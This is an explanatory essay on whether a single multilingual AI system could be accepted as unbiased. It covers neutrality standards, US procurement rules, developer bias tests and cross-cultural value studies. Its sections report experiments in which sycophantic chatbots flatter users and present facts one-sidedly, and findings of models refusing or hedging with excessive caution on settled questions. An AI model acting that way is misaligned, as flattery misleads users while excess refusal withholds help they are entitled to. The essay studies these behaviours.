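# Can one multilingual, multicultural AI system be accepted as unbiased by everyone?

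## What would it mean for everyone to accept one AI system as unbiased?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. A developer usually offers the same model in many countries, so it answers questions from people who speak different languages and hold different religious and political views. People disagree about whether all these users could accept the model as unbiased, and two of the best-known people in the industry have said that not everyone could.

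Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in March 2023 that "no two people are ever going to agree" that one model is unbiased on every topic (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). The podcast host Lex Fridman had brought up a complaint by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who had asked ChatGPT to praise Joe Biden and Donald Trump and found that the passage on Biden was longer. Altman acknowledged that the earlier version's bias was nothing to be proud of and said GPT-4 was much better. To address the remaining disagreement, he proposed giving each user finer control over the model.

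Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came to much the same conclusion on the same podcast in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Google's Gemini had just produced pictures of a Black George Washington and of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, apparently because Google had overcorrected for bias. LeCun said an unbiased system is impossible because "bias is in the eye of the beholder", so however a model is adjusted, some people will see it as biased. He compared AI to the press, where democracies rely on many outlets rather than a single neutral one. He therefore argued that companies should release models openly, so that any group can adapt one to its own language and values. Both remedies mean giving up on a single shared answer, and each suited the speaker's employer, since OpenAI sells a model that users can steer and Meta was giving its models away.

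LeCun conflated two claims, that no system can be unbiased and that "you cannot have a system that is perceived as unbiased by everyone", which is a prediction about how people will react. These claims would be equivalent if bias were only a perception. But LeCun also said that some facts are indisputable, and he faulted the Gemini pictures for being false, regardless of who was looking at them. So at least some bias exists independently of perception, and people can be wrong about whether a system has it. Altman's claim that no model will have agreement on "every topic" is very likely true, because one disagreement about one topic is enough to make it true, but it leaves open how far agreement could reach.

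The opposing hope is that one model could win broad, though not unanimous, acceptance by learning from all the world's cultures and taking its rules from the world's people. The clearest statement of this hope also comes from Altman. In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025), he described a model that learns from the writing of all humanity, follows written rules on which OpenAI invites comment, and reflects a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. In 2023 he had described an ideal version in which every person on earth would deliberate, as at the US Constitutional Convention, and settle on rules that nobody fully wanted but everybody found good enough. He called this impractical as stated and wondered how close one could get. Even then he expected agreement only on very broad limits, with countries and users free to differ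 within them.

Carlson objected that the world's literature is at war with itself, and asked how OpenAI had chosen between the Marquis de Sade and the Gospel of John. Altman replied that the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and that "at the end we had to make some decisions". He was conceding that a model that has learned from everything has learned conflicting values, and that somebody still has to choose between them. Similarly, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that greater intelligence will not by itself settle trade-offs between values. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) accepts that no one set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone, and asks the public to help shape the model's starting point.

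At a banking conference in July 2025, an economist asked Altman about lenders using AI for credit scoring. He answered that "humans are quite biased" and that AI, "correctly built", could be a significant "debiasing force in many industries" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). MRC Free Speech America, a project of a conservative American media-monitoring group, reported that he had called AI unbiased. But his answer was a conditional forecast about what AI might do for decisions such as lending, and it does not contradict what he said in 2023 about models and disputed topics. MRC Free Speech America itself rejects the existing product. It counted it as bias that five of six chatbots would not directly affirm that Jerusalem is Israel's capital (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). People who regard the city's status as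 unsettled would probably have complained if the chatbots had affirmed it.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Most of a model's knowledge comes from training on text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. For GPT-4, Altman listed the sources of text as open-source databases, material from partners and things found on the internet. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use because it only continues a text in a likely way. As an example, Altman told Carlson that early models, when asked in what year "President Tucker Carlson" was born, tended to supply a year without correcting the false premise. In the training text, a question like that normally has a number for an answer.

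Opinions can get in the same way. If most of the training text on a disputed subject leans one way, the most likely continuation will tend to lean that way too. Coverage therefore matters, meaning how much of the world's languages and cultures the text contains, and in what proportions. The proportions matter as much as the range because unadjusted web text weights people by how much they publish, so a language with many speakers and few websites has little influence. A developer can change the proportions, but is then choosing the weights in Altman's weighted average.

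Post-training is the later stage, in which example answers, human ratings or written principles shape how the model behaves. With example answers, a person writes a good reply and the model learns to imitate it. With ratings, a rater picks the better of two replies to the same question, a second, smaller network learns to predict such choices, and the developer adjusts the main model until its replies score well with that network. Post-training uses far less data than the training on text, so a fairly small number of raters has a large influence. According to the extracts in New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword*, Altman told Fridman that the raters' bias was the kind that made him most nervous, and that OpenAI was still working out how to check that it had a representative sample. Written principles are the most visible of these tools. OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec, which describes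 the behaviour it trains its models towards and tests them against.

The last influence is the instructions a model receives when it is used. A business that builds a product on the model can give it standing instructions, and the user can then add requests. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb, apply to everyone. Businesses and users can override lower-ranked defaults, so someone who wants a one-sided speech can ask for one. OpenAI treats objectivity as an especially firm default that only an explicit instruction can override.

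Default behaviour here means what a model says when neither the user nor the deploying business has asked for a particular viewpoint. Most of the dispute over bias is about this default behaviour. A slant in the answer to a plain question reaches people who never chose it, unlike the slant in a partisan speech that a user requested. Altman told Carlson that he lost more sleep over small decisions about how the model behaves than over big moral ones, since hundreds of millions of people talk to it every day. He had also conceded to Fridman, in remarks collected by New Atlas, that a default made "as neutral as possible" is "not that neutral" once it has to serve more than one person.

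Public input means any procedure for asking people outside the developer which values or rules a model should follow. It mainly affects post-training, through the choice of raters and the content of the written principles, but it can also help set the limits on what users may change. Wider coverage in the training text can give a model the arguments and customs of people who would otherwise be left out, but it does not determine which view becomes the default. Public input can influence that choice, though it cannot give the model knowledge of a language that was barely in the training text.

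### Who counts as everyone

A group here is a set of people who share a language, a nation, a religion or a political view. These categories overlap. LeCun mentioned a project to make Meta's Llama 2 model speak all 22 of India's official languages, so India alone contains at least 22 language groups, each with its own religious and political divisions. English and Arabic are each spoken in many nations. People within a group also disagree. Carlson contrasted the views of "most Africans" on gay marriage with those of the average Middle American, but a minority of Africans disagree with that majority, and Middle Americans hold a range of views.

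Whether a model counts as accepted can depend on how people are grouped. Suppose 70% of a country's people speak the majority language and 30% speak a minority one. If 80% of the majority-language speakers approve of a model and only 30% of the minority-language speakers do, national approval is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%, or 65%. The model then has majority approval in the country as a whole but not among minority-language speakers.

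"Everyone" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean every individual, in which case one dissenter is enough for a system to fail, and Altman and LeCun's prediction is safe. It can also mean most members of every group with a serious stake. That standard is still demanding, but evidence could show whether a model meets it, and a developer could make gradual progress toward it. Finally, it can mean a majority of all users, which is much easier to achieve but would let large groups outvote small ones.

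### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance means that members of a group do in fact approve of a system or treat it as fair, while acceptability means that the group has good reason to accept it, whatever its members now think. The distinction comes from work on risky technologies. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, the philosopher Taebi (2016) uses social acceptance for the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology, and ethical acceptability for a judgement that considers the moral issues the technology raises. He argues that policymakers who look only at acceptance can miss ethical problems, especially when the risks cross borders or fall on later generations. A survey can establish that people accept a system, but establishing that it is acceptable also requires an argument about what counts as a good reason.

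Flattering chatbots can seem unbiased without being unbiased. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed divisive political topics, such as gun control, with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, though the second result is less informative because the researchers had set those chatbots up to disagree. Yet the validating chatbots presented the facts one-sidedly, and this one-sidedness made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. This is a problem for measuring bias by asking users. A single model that flattered every user in this way might come close to universal acceptance while giving opposing camps opposite selections of facts.

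The appeal of an AI that agrees with you extends beyond politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the flattering version were more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

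Naveed and Fain (2026) report an example of the reverse in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave one model several different sets of instructions and tested it with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model with no special instructions. Yet people who then used the assistants rated the accurate version less trustworthy, respectful and satisfying than the ordinary one. Its accuracy gave them only a partial reason to prefer it, since the researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and not in the conversations that people rated, and an assistant can be right about facts and still handle a policy argument unfairly. The deliberately sycophantic versions scored no better with users than the ordinary model, which was already fairly agreeable.

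Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI researchers said the public probably perceives more bias in the company's models than their tests had found. They may well be right. Altman had pointed out in 2023 that if a model answers the same question 10,000 times, the typical user sees something like the middle answer, while people share screenshots of the worst one. But OpenAI used its own tests and its own definition of bias, so a group that defines bias differently has little reason to treat the result as conclusive.

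## Can one answer meet every common standard of being unbiased?

OpenAI's definition of bias is one of several in use. Four standards come up often in arguments about whether a model is unbiased, and researchers have recently proposed a fifth.

Equal service is the standard that a model should be equally accurate and useful for every group. A model that got 90% of tax questions right in English and 60% in Swahili would fail it, even if its answers had no political slant in either language. Among official documents, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) comes closest to using this standard. This memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies that they will sometimes need benchmarks comparing a model's performance across languages.

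Under the standard of representation, the opinions a model expresses should match those of a stated population. Academic researchers apply this standard when they ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with the public's. They have to say which population they mean, because a model that matches Californians may not match Texans. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these studies give no argument for treating the distribution of public opinion as neutral. If most of a population holds a prejudice, a representative model will express it too.

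The standard of consistency across languages requires a question to get the same answer in substance in every language, though the wording and examples can vary. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version, in which a model responds the same way regardless of what it knows about the user, including where the user lives.

The standard of balance requires a model to set out the main opposing views on a disputed question and favour none. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ask for something like this.

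Stray and colleagues propose a new standard, maximum equal approval. It rules out any answer if another would get more approval from both opposing sides, then selects the remaining answer that the sides approve of most equally. Unlike balance, it depends on how people react to an answer, not on what the answer contains.

### One policy, two language groups

Suppose half of a model's users speak language A and half speak language B, and that 70% of A speakers and 20% of B speakers support a policy. Researchers ask the model many times in each language whether it supports the policy, and count how often the answer is yes.

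The developer could match each group, so that the model's answer is yes 70% of the time in A and 20% in B. This represents both groups. It also represents the whole population, because the average over all users is 45%. But it is inconsistent, and a bilingual user could discover this by switching languages.

Alternatively, the model could say yes 45% of the time in both languages. That is consistent and still represents the population as a whole, but it is 25 points off the share of yes answers in each group. It isn't balanced either, because the 45% only appears over many conversations, and a person who asks once gets just a yes or a no.

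Pooling looks worse for small groups. If A speakers are nine times as numerous, the pooled figure is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%, or 65%, which is 5 points from the figure for A speakers and 45 from the figure for B speakers. The two gaps add up to 50 points for any shared figure between 20% and 70%, so the developer can only choose how to divide them. Keeping the figure at 45% would divide them evenly, but then each B speaker would count nine times as much as each A speaker, and the model would no longer represent the population as a whole.

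Third, the model could express no opinion and summarise the case for and against in both languages. The summary is balanced and consistent, but it matches neither group's opinions. Readers who took the equal space to mean that opinion was evenly split would be wrong by 20 points about A speakers and by 30 about B speakers. The model could correct that impression by adding the poll results, which are the same in either language, but it would still not express anybody's opinion.

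| Answer, with groups of equal size | Represents each group | Represents everyone pooled | Consistent across languages | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes 70% of the time in A, 20% in B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes 45% of the time in both | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same two-sided summary in both | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Any of the three could meet equal service if the model is as well informed and as fluent in one language as in the other. We cannot work out from these numbers whether any of them achieves maximum equal approval, because a supporter of the policy may still approve of a fair summary that includes the case against it.

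So no single answer meets every standard here. But representing each group conflicts with staying consistent only because of the gap between 70% and 20%, and the conflict would disappear on a question where the two groups agreed.

### Does the impossibility of neutrality rule out acceptance?

Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can be truly politically neutral, meaning that it doesn't favour some political viewpoints over others. On theoretical grounds, they argue that neutrality itself takes a position, because it rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political too. In their view, saying nothing doesn't help, since inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because the consequences of an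 answer are uncertain and the intent behind it is hard to observe. Their technical reasons are the biases of training text and human raters and the randomness in a model's output.

The argument about moderate views shows that a centrist answer is not neutral, but a model can describe several positions without adopting the middle one. The argument about verification shows that people could not be sure a system was neutral, but the system might still be neutral. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) discusses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Rawls thought that neutrality of effect was hopeless because institutions such as schools inevitably shift the social climate. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably does so too, but its developer can still aim not to favour a side.

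Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the AI systems in use.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get frustrated, and may miss information such as what their rights are |
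| Avoidance | The model offers related information but no direct answer | The answer can confuse people, or hint at a view through the fact it picks |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and answers get long |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats users and similar topics alike | Answers cannot fit personal needs |
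| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Users may be swayed even when they know of the bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases coexist | Users face contradictory answers, and unsafe systems may spread |

Several of these approximations resemble the standards above. Reasonable pluralism is close to balance, and uniform neutrality becomes consistency across languages if the language of the question is among the things the model must ignore. Reflective neutrality is like representation in which the user is the only person represented. It also looks much like the flattery that led people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments to judge one-sided chatbots unbiased, so it may be the approximation that wins approval most easily.

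At least one approximation of neutrality, presenting several reasonable viewpoints, was already practical in early 2025. Fisher and colleagues put political opinion questions to four models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o responded this way 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 in about 8%. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o itself sorted the answers into categories, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

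The lack of a perfectly neutral system would rule out acceptance only if people demanded perfect neutrality, and they often accept referees and judges they know to be fallible. Neutrality is also not necessary for acceptance, as the flattering chatbots showed. Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that no system will be accepted. They even allow that one form of neutrality, not justifying political principles by the superiority of one conception of the good life, may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. Groups that share those values have no reason to reject a system for presupposing them, but a group that thinks false doctrines deserve no hearing does, and even-handedness will not remove that reason. The impossibility argument is therefore a serious obstacle to acceptance by literally every individual, and a much weaker one to acceptance by most members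 of most groups.

The same paper contains a better pessimistic argument. If perfect neutrality is unattainable, somebody has to choose among imperfect versions of it, and groups can disagree about the choice. Institutions that have tried to define an unbiased model have chosen differently.

### The White House's definition

President Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want factual information, and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not manipulate its responses in favour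 of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" makes this partly a rule about aim, in Rawls's sense. A model that picked up an unintended slant from its training text would not obviously break that part of the rule. The order also lets vendors be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions, which Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. The order contains no test or threshold for bias, and the only ideology it names as an example comes from one side of American politics.

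In December 2025 OMB told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics, and for details of any changes a vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

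The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause in March 2026 that again called DEI an ideological dogma, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A revised draft in June kept the unbiased AI principles. A coalition including the privacy organisation EPIC objected that the draft did not explain how developers should implement or measure terms such as "objectivity" and "historical accuracy".

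The final clause mostly stops trying to define "unbiased". According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), it largely drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for bias, for unsolicited ideological content and for "other factors determined by the Government", and to suspend a model at any time. Vendors therefore have a lighter duty than before, but it is less clear what would count as failing to meet it. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

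### The developers' tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each turned their definition into a score. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. It penalises five things:

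- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, with liberal ones producing more than conservative ones.

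OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes recipes, homework and computer code. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, and it does not say what share of the political answers were biased. The test covers only US English and leaves out answers that draw on web search. OpenAI reports early signs that the same types of bias appear in other regions, which would mean the five categories apply there too, but not that the scores are equally low. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* nevertheless includes keeping ChatGPT politically neutral among its aims for elections around the world.

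Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models treat opposing political perspectives symmetrically. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing perspectives. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both responses show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Two further measures are how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

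A model can treat opposing sides equally across two responses without presenting both sides in either one. Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses. A model can do well on the main measure by writing equally persuasive essays for two partisans, though each partisan sees only one essay. Anthropic also acknowledges that the test focuses on US politics, covers only one reply at a time and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. When GPT-5 graded the same responses, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time on even-handedness. This suggests the grading is consistent, but both models could make the same mistakes. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

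Stray and colleagues complain that company tests are proprietary, cover only the American liberal–conservative divide, and never measure what people think of the answers. The first complaint is unfair to Anthropic, which published its dataset and grading instructions. The other two largely hold for both companies' tests.

The same behaviour can also be unbiased by one definition and biased by another. Fisher and colleagues treat a refusal to discuss abortion as an approximation of neutrality, while OpenAI and Anthropic generally count it against the model. A model that voiced political opinions in exact proportion to the public's would be perfectly representative, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for expressing any. GPT-5 was OpenAI's least biased model on OpenAI's test but came fifth of six on Anthropic's. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, because the Claude models ran with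 standing instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none, although Gemini also had none and came first.

### Where facts end and values begin

Balance is only appropriate for some questions. Evidence could settle a factual question, at least in principle, while the answer to a value question depends partly on what people care about. Stray and colleagues use this distinction to choose topics for their study, including questions like whether to favour carbon taxes and excluding questions like whether climate change is occurring.

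Giving both sides equal weight is misleading when a fact is settled. If a user asks whether human activity causes climate change and the model gives one paragraph to each side, every sentence may be accurate, but the layout suggests that the evidence is evenly divided. Fisher and colleagues call this problem "both-sidesism" and warn that it lends weak views undeserved legitimacy. Anthropic's even-handedness measure carries a similar risk because it rewards a model for offering evidence of similar strength for both sides, and on some topics one side has less evidence. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be accurate, but none of the three measures checks whether it is.

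Many political questions combine facts and values. A careful answer about a carbon tax, for example, would plainly state the evidence on whether it cuts emissions, and present both sides on whether the cut is worth higher fuel prices. This works when people agree on which parts of a question are factual, but they often disagree.

One reason is that each side has an incentive to get its own claims classed as facts, since the model will assert a fact but set a rival view beside an opinion. The executive order, for example, presents DEI as an ideology that displaces truth, and the Federal Register text lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts involved. Researchers who study unconscious bias regard its size and effects as things to measure. A supporter of the order could reply that "systemic racism" combines a measurable gap, such as one in loan approvals, with a moral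 judgement about its cause. Both have a point, and the order gives little guidance on what a model that must be both truthful and non-ideological should say when a user asks whether systemic racism exists. MRC Free Speech America treated Jerusalem's status as Israel's capital as a plain matter of fact, but that dispute is similar because the answer depends partly on whose recognition counts.

People also regard some values as settled. Fisher and colleagues designed their test so that questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for a direct answer rather than a survey of viewpoints. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, which the researchers counted as excessive caution. Many people would agree that a model should not present two sides on slavery. But the right to freedom of religion is a value, not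 a scientific finding, and some governments and religious movements contest parts of it, including the right to leave a religion.

Anthropic asks Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist. Both rules depend on whose consensus counts. If 95% of A speakers supported a policy and 95% of B speakers opposed it, each group could sincerely say that the moral question was settled and a two-sided answer was false balance. A developer that looked at both groups together would find no consensus and would ask the model for a balanced answer, which each group might regard as biased against it.

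## Does learning from more languages and cultures make a model's values less one-sided?

Training on more languages and cultures makes a model work better for more people, and models still fall well short of serving everyone equally. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five models the same articles in English and in professional translations, and asked the same questions about each version. The models always answered in English, so the test measured how well they understood a language such as Swahili, not how well they wrote it. On the harder questions, scores across 16 languages averaged about 17% below the English score.

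Languages with fewer digital resources tended to have larger gaps. But Portuguese, which has plenty of text online, already showed most of the loss, and Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, which counts the words an answer shares with an English reference answer. A model given the English article can reuse its wording. Human judges who compared pairs of answers blind preferred those from better-resourced languages in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference, so the gap is probably real but smaller than 17% suggests.

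The link to coverage is clearer in translation. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then checked how much meaning survived. Quality had a correlation of 0.86 with each language's share of a large public collection of web pages, measured on a logarithmic scale. English makes up about 41% of that collection and Fijian about 0.0001%. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but little text, because the Philippine internet is mostly in English. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI data services, also found that the disadvantage for poorly covered languages is shrinking with each generation of models.

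A Zulu speaker who gets worse medical answers from a model has good reason to object to it, whatever its opinions are. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or medically specialised model averaged above 60%. In *LoWAgent* (2026), which tests models on website tasks, even GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 did worse outside English.

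A model stores everything it learns in a fixed quantity of internal numbers, so each added language leaves less room for the others. But languages also help each other, since a model that has learned Spanish has already learned much of what it needs for Catalan. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in 774 training runs. To measure the help, it compared models that learned two languages in equal parts with models that learned only one, and counted how much text each needed to reach the same skill. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs that shared a script or a language family helped each other most, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

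Longpre and colleagues then estimated what it takes to quadruple the number of languages without making the model worse at any of them. The developer needs 2.74 times as much text in total and a model 1.4 times as large, which together require about 3.8 times the computing power. Because the text grows less than fourfold, each language needs about 32% less text (1 − 2.74/4), and what the model learns from the other languages makes up the difference. These estimates come from models much smaller than the leading ones, but they suggest that a developer with enough text and computing power can add languages without making the model worse at the old ones.

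All of these studies measure skill. If English text helps a model learn Danish, the model might also pick up English speakers' assumptions, and researchers would have to test its values to find out.

### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

The usual test applies the standard of representation by comparing a model's answers with those of a national population. Durmus and colleagues introduced the current form of this method in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international opinion surveys. Many later studies use the World Values Survey, in which representative samples in dozens of countries answer the same questions about family, religion, work and politics.

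*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) used this method to test whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values better. Because models tend to agree with whatever they are asked about, the researchers told each model to imagine surveying a number of random people on a topic and to write out the replies, rather than asking it the survey questions directly. A second model labelled each reply as for or against, which gave a percentage in favour for every topic. The score was the correlation between two rankings of the topics by support, one for the model and one for the real population.

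One study compared models' language skills with how well they matched local values in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, the models with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. In OpenAI's family, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, that was true only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local values worse. Each family had only three models, so a single odd result could change the trend, and all of the models are now old. Still, the study shows that better language skills do not automatically bring a better match.

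The models did not simply have American values either. With Dutch prompts, five of the six were closer to American than to Dutch opinion. With Danish prompts, three were closer to American opinion, and with Portuguese prompts, none were.

The method has serious weaknesses, which Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked about the same topic in different words, the percentages in the models' answers varied much more than they do between random samples of real respondents. A model's consistency predicted its match with local values better than its language skill did. The best scores for that match were only about 0.4, whereas most pairs of countries in the study correlate with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of that shortfall must be due to noise rather than foreign values.

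Another weakness is that the researchers used language as a proxy for culture. They treated a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane, which is usually right. But a prompt in Portuguese could come from Brazil or Portugal, whose values differ, and a prompt in English could come from almost anywhere. A correlation between rankings also ignores the overall level of support, so a model that overstated support for every topic by 10 points could still get a perfect score.

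*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) compared two models from American developers with two from Chinese developers. The models were asked, in both English and Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. For example, the American models generally agreed that countries should ban unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. Overall, each pair leaned the same way as published measures of its home country's culture, and changing the language of the prompt made little difference. This suggests that the developer matters more than the prompt language, though political questions would need to be tested separately. However, the main comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed, which makes them look further apart than they are.

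Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence. Bagheri Nezhad also warns that researchers nearly always measure culture through a proxy, such as a country, a language or a set of survey answers. National averages are a poor proxy because people in the same country disagree a lot.

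### People cannot choose an answer they never see

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured that disagreement using ordinary requests to a chatbot, such as help with writing or travel. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests in a local language and chose the best of four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the responses by hand, one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a Llama model's normal answer.

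Most of the requests tested values on one of two scales that political scientists use to summarise the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, the average person was near the middle of both scales, but many people leaned towards each combination of values.

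The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o score the answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the answers were on the secular and self-expression side, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. That figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each scale. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models. The 41% overstates the match because it includes people who are more secular than any model.

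The lean was weaker when prompts were in French, Italian or Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. But matching each country's average would not solve the problem, because most of the disagreement is within countries.

This one-sidedness also makes human ratings less useful for correcting it, because raters usually choose between responses that a model wrote. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a religious rater sees four secular responses, they have to pick one of them, and the developer doesn't learn what they wanted. When the models wrote sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one. Making the models' wording more random did not reliably help.

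To address this, Zhang and colleagues have one model write all four responses together and tell it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a second of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn from the more varied sets. They had GPT-4o play a rater who always preferred a given kind of value, then trained Llama models on its choices. Training on ordinary responses barely changed the Llama models, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With varied responses from a single model, the fine-tuned versions beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons on the value they were meant to learn. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the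 experiment shows that models can learn the preference but not that real people would like the result. The researchers have since used the method to collect and publish the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

This simple instruction was enough to get traditional answers from the models, so their training text must have contained enough traditional material to learn from, even though they didn't give those answers by default. More text from religious or traditional communities might make such answers better informed, but it would not necessarily make them the default. A developer can use negatively correlated sampling to learn what different people want. When those people want opposite things, the developer still needs an aggregation rule, a method for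 turning conflicting preferences into one choice.

### Personal advice in ten countries

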